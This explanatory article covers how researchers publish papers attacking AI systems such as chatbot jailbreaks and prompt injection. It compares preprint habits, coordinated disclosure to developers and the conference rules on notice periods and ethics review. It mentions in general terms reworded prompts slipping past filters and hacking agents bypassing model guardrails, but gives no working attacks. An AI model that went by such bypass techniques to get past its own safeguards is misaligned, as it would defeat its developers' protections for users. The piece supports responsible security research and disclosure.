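# Publishing attacks on AI systems: fast publication in machine learning and advance notice to developers

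## How attack papers reach the public and what advance notice means

An attack paper is a research paper that shows how to make a machine learning system fail, leak data or break the rules set by its developer, the company that builds or runs the system. Anyone who writes one can put it online within days. Computer security has a different custom. People who find a flaw in someone else's product tell the maker privately, allow weeks or months for a repair, and only then publish. Both customs apply to attack papers, so researchers have to decide how much of each to follow.

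A doctoral student might have a working jailbreak for a commercial chatbot, which is an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. The conference she is aiming for stops taking submissions next week, she suspects that another group has had the same idea, and the developer has not answered the message she sent two weeks ago. The developer cannot simply order her to keep waiting. In *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reminds other federal agencies that anyone who holds information about a flaw can publish it at any time, without warning. CISA adds that doing so may let attackers exploit the flaw before there is a fix, and may bring legal consequences for the person who publishes.

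### Why machine learning papers appear early

Most disciplines publish their main results in journals, but computer scientists have shifted towards conferences. *Beyond Journals* (2026), a study of how Hungary evaluates computer science research, gives conferences' fixed, pre-announced deadlines as one of three reasons. In machine learning, three conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, hold much of the prestige, and competition to get in has grown. ICML received 1,676 submissions in 2017 and 12,107 in 2025, according to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025), and 26,600 valid submissions in 2026, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper on peer review in the field. Submissions to ICLR 2027 look set to exceed 60,000, a figure that *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. Su and colleagues describe a 2021 NeurIPS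 experiment which showed that a second, independent set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Authors who wait for acceptance before publishing therefore can't be sure when their work will come out.

A preprint is a paper that its authors put online, usually on the open repository arXiv, before or without peer review. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the repositories do only basic screening, typically post a paper within a few days, and attach a permanent date stamp. Researchers treat the stamp as proof of priority, the credit for being first to make a result public. Priority matters a good deal where reviewers judge papers mainly on novelty.

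Zhou and colleagues interviewed fifteen academics in AI and human-computer interaction, and nine of them described preprinting as a norm of their community. One, a doctoral student in language processing, recalled that his field's main conference, ACL, used to forbid authors to post or publicise a paper for two months before submission, and had recently dropped the rule. He used to post his papers after acceptance but had started posting them earlier. The group was small, and the researchers did not choose its members for any work on attacks, so the interviews describe the habits of the field in which attack papers appear but do not directly address notice to developers. Large AI companies have the same habit. *Rejoinder* points out that they release much of their research in reports without waiting for peer review.

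The student can meet her deadline next week without making the attack public, as long as the conference keeps submissions confidential. Posting the preprint would make the attack public. If she holds it back, she keeps her place at the conference but gives up the early date stamp, which she would want if the other group posted first.

### Telling the developer first

The security custom developed around ordinary software. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled reports of flaws since 1988. Its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes disclosure as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, by Koch, Hartung and colleagues, divides a typical case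 into four steps. The researcher identifies the flaw, confirms that it can be reproduced, works out who is responsible for it, and sends them a report with instructions for reproducing it.

The notice period is the time between telling the developer about a finding and making it public. One recommendation among security conferences is 45 to 90 days. An embargo is a promise not to publish before a set date. A researcher can give notice without accepting an embargo, for instance by telling the developer on Monday that the paper will go online on Friday.

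Private disclosure means telling the developer and never publishing. Attackers learn nothing from it, but the developer has little reason to hurry, and someone else can find the flaw if it isn't repaired. Full disclosure means publishing all the details immediately, usually with less than a day's warning or none. The developer then has to act, but until it does, every reader has an attack that works. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the developer privately and publishes after an agreed or announced time. The publication date gives the developer a reason to act, and until then attackers have no paper to learn from.

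Many authors call this last form "responsible disclosure", and Koch and colleagues describe it under that name as accepted standard practice in security research. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes "responsible" disclosure, in which the finder sets the timetable and the maker has to adapt, from coordinated disclosure, in which the two negotiate a date and publish together. CERT/CC considers the word "responsible" too vague, because telling a maker about a flaw may not be enough to get users a fix. It also accepts that a case can end in full disclosure if the parties cannot agree on a date. The student who has had no reply cannot negotiate a date, but she can still follow the custom in its looser sense by naming one in a second message and keeping to it.

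The argument from incentives is plausible, but disclosure has more mixed effects in practice. Koch and colleagues cite earlier work by Arora and others, who found that attackers exploited patched flaws more than secret flaws or flaws published without a patch. One possible reason is that a patch shows attackers where to look. A longer wait does not always make users safer either. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), CISA, the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners warn that malicious actors may find the same flaw independently during a long embargo, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. They want the two sides to adjust the embargo together to allow time to develop and test a fix, and then to publish without undue delay.

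All of this assumes that the developer can repair the flaw and can tell when the repair is complete. That is often reasonable for conventional software, where a programmer corrects the faulty code and the exploit stops working. But a model's behaviour comes from its training data, and there may be no faulty line to correct. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that a remedy may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states against which to judge the result. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly reports in *Securing AI* that patches often fix the flaw only in part, and that they can be very expensive or make the model perform worse. A developer that runs its model as an online service can at least change it for all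 customers at once. It might add a filter that catches the prompts in the paper, but a reworded prompt might soon get past it. Users usually cannot see which version they have, so a researcher whose attack stops working may not know whether the developer has fixed the weakness or only blocked her examples. Some authors conclude that advance notice is pointless for flaws of this kind.

### The author's choices

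Researchers who write an attack paper must decide whom to tell, when to tell them, how much detail to publish, and when to release the artifacts (the code, data or prompts that accompany the paper). These decisions are separate, so a researcher who gives early notice can still publish everything.

Researchers who find an attack can struggle to work out whom to tell, even when it affects only one company's chatbot. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel suited which flaw, and developers often had two or three addresses for different kinds of report. The paper links this confusion to the practice of posting jailbreaks straight to social media. When an attack works on several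 companies' models, the researcher has to write to each company, because recipients do not pass reports on by default. Reporting forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's bug bounty (a programme that pays people who report flaws) to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a reporting scheme open to flaws in any AI system. Longpre and colleagues built a single form, also named FLARE-AI, that can send one report to many recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, one of these recipients is CERT/CC, whose staff can alert other affected companies.

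Some flaws have no obvious person or organization to notify. CERT/CC once published a note on the finding that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a model to data, is open to inputs that make it misclassify. In the CERT/CC guide, its staff ask who should be contacted to coordinate a repair. The mathematicians who defined the method have not deployed any products, and nobody has a list of the products that depend on it. CSET argues that where developers cannot fully repair their models, reports should also go to users, because users will have to make more of the security decisions.

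An author may write to the developer as soon as the attack works, on the day of submission, after acceptance, on the day the preprint appears, or never. Early notice gives the developer the most time for a repair, but it also leaves the most time for a rival to publish first. A developer's silence complicates the decision, because staff may be testing the attack or may not have opened the message. The agencies behind the 2026 joint guide suggest contacting the researcher within two to three business days. However, CERT/CC reports that many companies are not ready to handle outside reports, some because they are small or new and others because they know their own trade but have little experience with internet security. The developer also needs to know the student's deadline. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that a reporter's plans to publish are critical for deciding which reports to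 handle first, yet only the CERT/CC and Google forms had a place for them.

Researchers can choose how much detail to publish, since a paper can describe a weakness without enabling every reader to exploit it. CERT/CC uses the term "limited disclosure" for withholding a working example or other technical details to slow attackers while a fix is on its way. With a jailbreak, there may be little to withhold except the attack itself, since readers can use a published prompt without further engineering. Withholding details can also hinder defenders. CSET recommends that people who disclose model flaws try harder to supply working exploits, because the owner of a customised model may have no other way to learn whether it is vulnerable.

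Researchers can publish a paper before they release its code and other artifacts. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes one such case, involving systems through which AI agents trade and pay. The researchers notified CORALOS, FETCH.AI and Google on 6 July 2026 and set a 90-day embargo, ending on 4 October. They posted the preprint in July without the exact code locations or working exploits, and promised to release the full artifacts when the embargo ended. Google's reward programme declined the reports, and the other two developers had not yet responded when the paper's disclosure statement was written. The preprint publicly dated the researchers' work and revealed the existence of the weaknesses and the names of the platforms almost from the start, but the developers had three months before the code was due. How useful the embargo was depends on how far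 a skilled reader could reconstruct the exploits from the preprint, which the statement does not establish.

### What the evidence can show

Calls for papers, in which conferences set their topics, deadlines and submission rules, show what organisers ask of authors but are an unreliable guide to what authors do. Koch and colleagues read the calls of ten security and privacy conferences and found that most either did not mention disclosure or did not make clear which kinds of finding they meant. Even so, 16 of the 23 security papers in their sample reported telling every responsible party. Conference calendars and the posting dates of preprints can show whether a notice period would have fitted before publication, though not whether anyone used the time. Counting papers that report notice is a more direct measure of what authors do, but it misses authors who notify a developer without mentioning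 it in the paper. Koch and colleagues consider this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

Authors' disclosure statements give names, dates and sometimes reasons, but only from the authors' side. Developers' policies set out the terms offered to researchers, but not how staff treat a report once it arrives. The policies have also tended to lag behind events. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of such policies, found that they took up AI flaws later than academic papers did and after real incidents had occurred. The first policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's, in late 2018. Studies of scientific credit can estimate how much a researcher loses by coming second, which helps in judging what a three-month wait puts at risk, if the results carry over from the fields studied. Interviews are the best source on motives, including those that authors would not put in a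 paper, but they cover small numbers of people who have agreed to talk.

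## What security conferences require

The four leading academic security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the USENIX Security Symposium, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS). Their rules for papers on attacks against AI models are the same as for papers on browsers, phones and networks. The organisers of all four can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but they differ on when authors should tell the developer about an attack and how fully authors must explain what they did. None of the conferences makes acceptance depend on a fixed notice period.

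### When the developer should hear

IEEE S&P comes closest to specifying a notice period. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the policy for the 2025 symposium. The organisers consider 45 to 90 days' notice before publication consistent with authors' ethical obligations. They link the lower figure to CERT/CC's disclosure policy and the upper one to that of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software. They present the range as "the committee's sense", so a shorter period does not automatically lead to rejection. They also discourage longer periods, which keep flaws from the public, but might make an exception if the company has shown convincingly that nobody knew of the flaw before and that the repair needs more time to reach everyone.

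IEEE S&P lets authors submit a paper before they notify anyone, but the paper must discuss in detail what they have done or plan to do about the vulnerability. The student with a deadline next week could submit first and write to the developer afterwards, as long as her paper described her plan to do so.

There is good evidence that this recommendation still stands for 2026, but none for 2027. Koch and colleagues found that the current IEEE S&P wording on vulnerability disclosure dates from 2021 and was still in use for the 2026 symposium, though they do not mention the number of days. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences and also list coordinated disclosure among what IEEE S&P encourages or asks for in some cases. The organisers sometimes revise their text within a year. IEEE S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium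 2026* carries a notice that the call had changed since the first of two submission rounds. Authors aiming for 2027 should check that year's call before relying on the 45 to 90 days.

USENIX, the association that runs the second conference, specifies when notice should start but not how long it should last. In the guidelines for its 2026 symposium, it expects researchers to disclose a vulnerability to the responsible party as soon as they discover it. The organisers reason that delay leaves users exposed, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently and a repair can take time. Authors can argue for a different timetable, but they must show that the delay benefits users or the public. Wanting to finish experiments before the developer can block the attack would not be reason enough. If authors have told nobody by the time they submit and cannot justify waiting, the conference may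 reject the paper. Unlike at IEEE S&P, the student would therefore need a convincing reason to submit first and notify the developer later.

Under the USENIX guidelines, authors should also state whom they notified and what happened as a result. When a flaw affects many organisations, as with a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots, authors may do better to go through a coordinating body such as CISA.

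NDSS has a lighter, long-standing rule, quoted by Koch and colleagues, that anyone submitting a paper with a "potentially high-impact vulnerability" should discuss their plan for responsible disclosure. A plan is enough, so researchers can notify developers after submitting, and those reporting a minor flaw need not discuss disclosure. The NDSS organisers expanded their ethics section for 2026, but the disclosure passage still covers only security vulnerabilities.

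Until 2025, the ACM CCS organisers addressed ethics in a single sentence, which asked authors submitting sensitive papers to convince reviewers that they had followed proper procedures and tried to minimise harm. For 2026, they require an ethics section in papers that raise ethical concerns, such as those analysing real-world vulnerabilities. Authors must weigh risks against benefits and describe how they limited harm, but responsible disclosure is mentioned only as an example of how to do so. Happe and Cito add that the organisers refer authors to the USENIX requirements for details, which indirectly brings in stricter guidance.

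### The stakeholder analysis

For 2026, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix, normally a stakeholder analysis. Authors first identify the people and organisations their research might affect, including companies, society and themselves. They describe the possible impact on each, which may be a tangible harm such as financial loss, or a violation of rights without tangible harm. They then list the steps they took to reduce the harms and the harms that remain. Finally, they justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it. The organisers warn authors not to decide first and look for a justification afterwards, and they note that the most ethical choice is sometimes to leave finished work unpublished.

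*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives practical help with the first of these steps. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, such as the people who maintain the software under study, from indirect ones, such as its users and the wider public. It also includes adversaries who might misuse the results. One worked example concerns a tool that tests the network software inside embedded devices. Attackers could run the same tool on other products, so the risk extends beyond the flaws the researchers found.

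For the student's jailbreak, the list of affected parties would include the developer, people whom somebody could harm with the chatbot's answers, and other companies whose models accept the same prompt. It would also include the student herself, because experiments on a commercial chatbot may break its terms of service. For 2025, USENIX wanted authors to justify any such breach in the paper. Under the 2026 guidelines, authors should have assessed the risks and concluded that the breach was appropriate, but they may leave out some or all of the details. Authors who test a live model must also consider the cost to the provider and the effect on its other customers, and scale the experiments down where they can.

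USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 symposium, revised on 7 July 2026, strongly encourages authors to include the appendix but no longer requires it. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every submission, and authors who write too little may have to supply more during the review. The organisers expect papers that use established approaches to need only limited analysis, and want to save the effort for work with new or substantial risks.

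The 2027 call does not repeat the expectation that authors disclose a vulnerability when they discover it. It refers authors to the 2026 guidelines for examples, frameworks and other help. A reviewer can still object that the developer should have been told earlier, and careful authors will follow the older rule. But under the 2027 call, authors who notify the developer late can argue that they have broken no stated condition of submission, which they could not argue in 2026.

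### Ten conferences compared

Koch and colleagues read ten conferences' calls for papers from 2018 to 2026 to see whether authors had to disclose privacy problems as well as security flaws, so they paid close attention to what each text covered. Happe and Cito looked at fewer conferences, and only for 2026, but checked more requirements, including ethics sections, harm analysis and the conference's right to reject papers. The table combines both readings with the USENIX and IEEE S&P texts.

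| Conference and latest call covered | Telling the developer | Ethics section |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P 2026 | Recommended; 45 to 90 days before publication in the 2025 text; paper must give steps taken or planned | Required |
| USENIX Security 2026 | Expected on discovery unless authors justify another timetable | Required, with stakeholder analysis or a justified alternative |
| USENIX Security 2027 | No rule in the call itself; refers to the 2026 guidelines | Strongly encouraged |
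| NDSS 2026 | Authors should discuss a plan if the vulnerability may have high impact | Required or encouraged in some cases |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Suggested as one way to reduce harm | Required if the paper raises ethical concerns |
| IEEE EuroS&P 2026 | Omitted; part of the call from 2022 to 2025 | No separate section; authors must address potential harms |
| ACM AsiaCCS 2026 | Omitted; authors must clarify ethical and legal concerns | No general requirement |
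| ACSAC 2025 | Plan for disclosure before publication is among the matters to discuss | Call has an ethics passage |
| RAID 2025 | Authors must discuss possible disclosure steps | Call has an ethics passage |
| PETS 2026 | Omitted | Call has an ethics passage |
| ESORICS 2026 | Omitted | Omitted |

An author whose paper fails at a conference with a strict rule can send it to one with no rule. But the lack of a rule in a call for papers is not permission, because all six conferences in Happe and Cito's comparison reserve the right to reject papers that deal inadequately with ethics. These include EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, whose organisers write only a sentence or two about ethics, so authors there have little way of knowing what would satisfy the reviewers.

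Not all the conferences in the table are making their rules stricter. ACM CCS added requirements for 2026, but EuroS&P dropped its reference to responsible disclosure that same year, and USENIX relaxed its format for 2027.

### How the rules developed

The leading security conferences had no written rules on research ethics until the 2010s. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) analysed 99 calls for papers from the top four conferences, dating back to 1998, and interviewed 20 researchers, including former programme chairs. They found the first mention of research ethics in the 2013 call for USENIX Security, which gave it one sentence. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and ACM CCS in 2017. Before that, programme committees were small enough to meet in one room and discuss each submission, and members could raise ethical concerns during those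 discussions.

The discussion began earlier, with botnets, networks of computers that criminals have taken over. In 2009, botnet researchers were arguing about whether it was acceptable to infiltrate one. Their debates led to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 as an ethical framework for research on information and communication technology. It takes four principles from medical research: beneficence, justice, respect for persons, and respect for the law and the public interest. Beneficence involves weighing harms against benefits. In the USENIX guidelines, respect for persons involves considering rights, such as informed consent, that researchers may have to observe even if ignoring them would lead to a good result.

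The principles can conflict when applied to an attack paper. Publishing a jailbreak may help many defenders and still expose a few people to serious harm. USENIX tells authors in that position to explain which principle they followed and why. The Menlo Report does not set a notice period, and some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed found the report hard to act on. In 2022, ten years after the report appeared, IEEE S&P became the first leading conference to mention it in a call for papers. NDSS and USENIX Security had done the same by 2025.

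IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022, a change many in the field connect with a controversy in 2021. University of Minnesota researchers had deliberately submitted code changes containing vulnerabilities to the open-source Linux kernel, to see whether the changes would get through. They had not asked for consent in advance, and the Linux developers objected. IEEE S&P accepted the resulting paper, known as "Hypocrite Commits", for its 2021 symposium. The case was mainly about experimenting on people without their agreement, not late notice of a flaw, but it showed that a paper with a serious ethical problem could pass review at a leading conference.

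Nine of the 20 interviewees mentioned "Hypocrite Commits" when explaining why conferences had become stricter. One senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way. Another plausible cause is the growth in submissions, which have more than doubled since 2020, because a committee that can no longer discuss every paper together needs another way to identify the difficult ones. The first USENIX committee was still fairly informal, with 15 experienced programme committee members taking on whatever cases the reviewers raised.

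USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for all papers in 2025, which surprised many authors. According to Hantke and colleagues, who cite a message from the programme chairs, the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the section. The figure presumably counts papers that the chairs rejected before full review, since leading conferences reject far more than a fifth of their submissions overall. It is evidence that organisers would enforce a rule about format, not that they rejected so many papers for unethical conduct or failure to notify a developer. Researchers who had warned every affected company could still have a paper rejected for omitting the section, and a weak explanation for warning nobody could meet the requirement.

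Hantke and colleagues say USENIX is the only leading conference that requires the section, but Happe and Cito list IEEE S&P as well. Hantke and colleagues studied calls for papers up to 2025, while Happe and Cito looked at 2026, so IEEE S&P may have added the requirement in between.

### What happens to a flagged paper

A research ethics committee normally sees only the papers that reviewers refer to it. Committee chairs described the process to Hantke and colleagues. A reviewer first marks a paper in the review form as needing ethical attention. The reviewer might flag a jailbreak paper, for example, because it does not mention notifying the developer. One or two committee members then read the paper and examine how the authors handled the problem. They question the authors through the submission system, which keeps the authors anonymous. The authors can reply, for example, that they notified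 the developer in March, or explain why they did not.

The committee then makes a recommendation to the programme chairs, who decide whether to accept the authors' explanation, ask for changes or reject the paper. Chairs have sometimes accepted a disputed paper and printed a statement about its ethics on the first page. They did this with Encore, a 2015 paper whose measurements of web censorship might have put users in repressive countries at risk. A senior researcher pointed out to Hantke and colleagues that authors often post preprints without such a statement, so people who read the paper there miss the warning.

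As of early 2026, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS had ethics committees, while ACM CCS left ethics review to its track chairs, each of whom oversaw papers in one research area. A track chair for machine learning security may know more about jailbreaks than a general committee, but chairs in different areas may judge similar cases differently. A central committee does not guarantee consistency either. One interviewee knew of a paper that one of the four conferences had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

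The process has two weaknesses that matter for advance notice. Reviewers who concentrate on the technical work may not flag a paper, and then no specialist looks at it. The committee also starts after the experiments are over. Authors who have not told the developer can often still do so during the review, so a missing notice is easier to put right than harm to people in an experiment. But when the committee asks late, the developer has less time to fix the problem. At USENIX Security in 2026, authors whose acceptance depended on final changes had at most two weeks to make them under supervision. That was enough time to add a paragraph about disclosure, but not enough to give the developer the 45 days that IEEE S&P recommends.

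### Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

The conference texts refer to vulnerabilities, and none of the disclosure passages described above has a separate rule for AI models. In ordinary software, a vulnerability lets someone do what the system's security should prevent, such as reading another person's files. With a jailbreak, the person typing the prompt is usually a legitimate customer using only the chat window, and any victim may be someone else. One could therefore regard a jailbreak as a breach of the developer's rules but not as a security flaw.

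IEEE S&P's 2025 policy has the wording that covers a jailbreak most easily. It applies to software flaws, weaknesses in hardware designs and "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems". A commercial chatbot is a deployed system. The phrase does not settle whether a failure to refuse is a vulnerability, but the organisers clearly did not want to limit the policy to faulty code. The policy would not cover an attack tested only on a model built for the experiment, unless the attack also worked on a product.

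USENIX lists jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in the text that a model reads) among the attacks on machine learning that its 2026 conference welcomed as topics. It would be odd to accept a jailbreak as a security attack when choosing papers and then deny that it exploits a vulnerability when considering disclosure, but the organisers do not connect the list of topics to the separate disclosure guideline. At NDSS, an author would also have to judge whether the impact might be high. A prompt that produces working instructions for a weapon would probably qualify, while one that produces mild insults probably would not. At ACM CCS, an author can largely avoid deciding whether a jailbreak exploits a vulnerability, because any paper that raises ethical concerns needs an ethics section.

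The two studies of calls differ in how broadly they interpret disclosure requirements. Koch and colleagues read "vulnerability" narrowly. They concluded that a call mentioning only vulnerabilities did not cover privacy problems in general, and similar reasoning could exclude jailbreaks. Happe and Cito took a broader view. They audited 54 papers on AI agents that carry out hacking tasks, and counted bypassing a model's guardrails (its trained refusals and filters) as a matter for coordinated disclosure. In their checklist for authors, they ask researchers to report such bypasses to the model's provider. But they list this separately from the usual vulnerability reports and call for a new common practice, which suggests that they do not think the field already accepts the duty. None of the papers they audited reported a bypass to the provider. This result does not show how researchers who publish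 jailbreaks behave, because most of the audited papers predate the 2026 rules and used the bypass as a means to get a model to attack a test system.

The broader reading fits the purpose of the rules better. USENIX bases its guideline on the harm people may be exposed to before anyone has begun a repair, and a jailbreak can expose people to harm with or without faulty code. Under that guideline, authors who think notice is pointless because the developer cannot repair the underlying weakness would have to argue the point and address what users gain or lose. A few weeks' notice could be worthwhile even if it only allows a partial measure, such as filtering the published prompts or monitoring more closely. Authors who attack a deployed chatbot would be wise to assume that the disclosure rules of all four conferences apply.

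### When publication happens

The IEEE S&P recommendation counts the notice period back from publication, but the text that Cranor and colleagues reproduce does not define "publication". A paper can become public when the authors post a preprint, when the publisher puts the accepted version online, or when the authors present it. Suppose the student writes to the developer on 1 March, posts her preprint on 8 March, and the conference version appears on 20 May. The notice period is 80 days if it ends with the conference version, which is within the recommended range, but only seven days if it ends with the preprint. Attackers could use the jailbreak from 8 March.

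The policy somewhat supports counting from the preprint. Its stated objection to longer windows is that they may keep vulnerabilities from the public for extended periods. The window is evidently meant to be the time before the public knows about the flaw, and a preprint with the working prompt ends that time. This reading also fits the aim of protecting users. A preprint that describes the weakness in general terms and withholds the prompts is a harder case, because readers learn that an attack exists but may not be able to repeat it.

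Even the conference version of a paper may come out sooner than authors expect. For its 2027 symposium, IEEE S&P requires the final text within one month of acceptance and publishes it immediately, rather than waiting for the meeting in May. An author who waits for acceptance before writing to the developer may not be able to give even 45 days' notice before publication.

USENIX avoids part of the difficulty by asking for notice on discovery and, at the latest, before submission, but it sets no minimum interval between the notice and a preprint. In the 2027 call, as it did for 2026, USENIX allows authors to post a preprint during the review and to disclose vulnerabilities "to vendors or the public". This permission appears among the rules on anonymous review and tells authors what they can do without endangering their anonymity. The 2026 guidelines warn that publishing an attack before the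 developer has heard of it can expose people to harm, so the permission should not be read as approval for doing so. But researchers who notify the developer and then post the preprint on the same day would break no explicit USENIX rule on timing. Reviewers could object only under the general requirement to limit harm.

Both conferences could close the gap by adding one sentence to their rules stating that the notice period ends when anyone outside the review can read enough to carry out the attack. This rule would bind only people who want to publish at the conference. A rejected paper could stay online as a preprint, and the rules don't cover researchers who never submit.

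### Proposals for better policies

Cranor and colleagues wrote their 2024 report for a working group of the Computing Research Association, a North American body of computing departments and laboratories. It addresses conference organisers across computing, including fields where ethics rules were still rare. They propose that conferences tell authors who find vulnerabilities to protect the people affected, often by notifying the company early enough for it to fix the problem before publication. A submission should describe the steps already taken, or give a plan and a timetable. Authors who think that disclosure is inappropriate or would cause more harm should explain why and say what else they are doing to reduce the danger.

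Their proposal doesn't specify a number of days, so it could accommodate both a filter that takes an afternoon and a model that needs months of retraining. It also leaves more to the judgement of reviewers. It is harder to apply to flaws that the developer can only partly repair. Cranor and colleagues say that in certain cases it may be right to withhold results until someone has successfully mitigated the problem. If "successfully" means that the attack no longer works in any form, researchers might have to wait indefinitely to publish some jailbreak papers. The advice is workable if reasonable measures by the developer are enough, but someone has to decide what is reasonable.

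Cranor and colleagues recommend that a separate ethics committee judge papers that raise ethical concerns. It would be smaller than the programme committee and have members from more disciplines. Leaving ethics to ordinary reviewers is simpler, but they may lack the knowledge or the time. Senior reviewers have more experience but may be overloaded if many of their papers need attention. With a separate committee, only a few people need extra training. The committee can work after the normal review, with conditional acceptance for papers that leave questions unresolved. USENIX has since tried a version of this mix of disciplines, pairing philosophers with technical members in 2025. Cranor and colleagues also warn that a reviewer could abuse the process by flagging a paper to delay the decision on it, which would hurt authors who are competing to publish first. They want organisers to watch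 both the timetable and the motives of those who raise objections.

Their report offers much less guidance on preprints. It credits preprint archives with making results available sooner, more widely and more cheaply, but notes that they lack the oversight that conferences and traditional publishers provide. It calls their place in responsible research a "work in progress" and proposes no rule on when an author should post. This omission is serious for attack papers because an attack often first becomes public in a preprint.

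Cranor and colleagues want each conference to publish the number of its ethics reviews and their outcomes in broad categories, while keeping individual cases confidential. They want professional societies to make this a condition of sponsorship. Authors could then see how often a conference acts on its rules. The chairs of USENIX Security 2026 made their process more open by publishing a report, between submission cycles, on how they run the conference and make decisions. USENIX links to the report from its submission site. Cranor and colleagues also ask universities not to penalise researchers who publish less because they took more care.

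Half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that the same conference changes its guidelines every year. The researchers propose a steering body for the whole field, with shared policies that individual conferences could adopt, and have started a public wiki to collect and discuss the existing ones. They also suggest that ethics committees check random samples of the papers nobody flagged and publish anonymised accounts of the papers rejected on ethical grounds. From these accounts, researchers who write attack papers could learn things that are missing from the calls for papers, such as whether a committee has ever treated a preprint as the end of the notice period.

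## What machine learning conferences require

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all ask authors to consider the harm their work might do. Of the three, only NeurIPS has a rule specifically for people who expose a security flaw in someone else's system, and it leaves the details to the system's owner. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, has the most demanding rule. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires researchers who find a new attack to give developers at least 30 days' notice before publishing it anywhere, and to document that notice. A paper on jailbreaking a chatbot could suit any of these conferences, so its authors' duties depend a good deal on where they submit it.

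### The NeurIPS Code of Ethics

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which covers topics ranging from research participants' pay to environmental damage, has one sentence on attack papers. Authors whose papers reveal a security flaw in someone's product "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". The sentence appears among suggestions for reducing harm, alongside advice on licences and data storage. It does not specify a number of days or call for evidence that authors told anyone.

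In effect, the developer's policy determines how much notice an author must give. If a company asks researchers to wait 90 days, an author who posts a preprint after ten has departed from the Code. If another company asks only that researchers use a particular form, an author can submit it, publish the same day and still claim to have complied. Authors at the same conference may therefore have to give very different amounts of notice for equally dangerous attacks.

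This arrangement makes some sense, because developers know their products better than a programme committee does and authors can look up the terms in advance. But developers have an interest in keeping embarrassing results quiet. A company could insist on approving the paper or ask for silence until it has fixed the problem, and the Code has no exception for unreasonable terms. An author could point out that "should" is weaker than "must", but she would be making that argument to reviewers after she had already departed from the terms. At IEEE S&P, by contrast, she could cite the organisers' view that 90 days is normally enough.

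The duty is unclear where the developer has no procedure. Read literally, the sentence imposes no duty on an author who has no procedure to follow. The duty is also unclear where the procedure covers software faults but not a model's behaviour, or where anybody can download the model. In the last case, the "system owner" might be the company that released the model or any of the firms running a copy.

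Another passage in the Code partly fills the gap. Researchers should consider whether applications of their work could open security vulnerabilities and, if so, take concrete steps to recommend or implement protection. Notifying the developer would be one such step, but so would proposing a defence in the paper. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) took the second approach. The organisers observed that a new adversarial attack might give malicious people an unfair advantage and expected authors to offer defences or other mitigations, "as is standard in computer security". Security researchers would also expect authors to warn the developer, since a defence that appears in the same preprint as the attack reaches the developer no sooner than it reaches attackers.

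Under its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS may respond to violations of any part of its Code by revoking a paper's publication status, informing the authors' institutions and passing their names to sister conferences. It can also investigate after publication. Organisers would probably not use the harshest of these penalties against an author who had misread a company's reporting page. They are more likely to use them where an author knew the procedure and deliberately ignored it.

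### Ethics review at NeurIPS 2026

Reviewers and area chairs, who each oversee reviews for a group of papers, can flag a submission for a possible breach of the Code. Flagged submissions go to specialist ethics reviewers, who are volunteers. For 2026, NeurIPS asked each of them to read up to five papers, either in the main period from 6 to 20 July or in an emergency period from 22 July to 13 August. Like the ordinary reviewers, they generally do not know who wrote the papers.

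Ethics reviewers comment on the risks and recommend changes for the revision. For a jailbreak paper, they might suggest that the authors report the attack through the company's form, remove the most dangerous prompts or explain why they told nobody. The authors can read the comments and reply. According to the NeurIPS handbook, they cannot upload a revised paper or other files during this exchange, and their replies must not identify them. A student who had written to the developer in April could say so in her reply but could not attach the email as proof.

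Reviewers cannot check with the developer, because the handbook forbids anyone in the review process to discuss a submission with outsiders. The same rule stops a reviewer who notices an unreported attack from warning the company. The conflict-of-interest rules are mainly about ties to the authors, so an employee of the company under attack could conceivably be assigned the paper, learn of the flaw and have to keep it from colleagues. Only the authors can give notice while the paper is under review.

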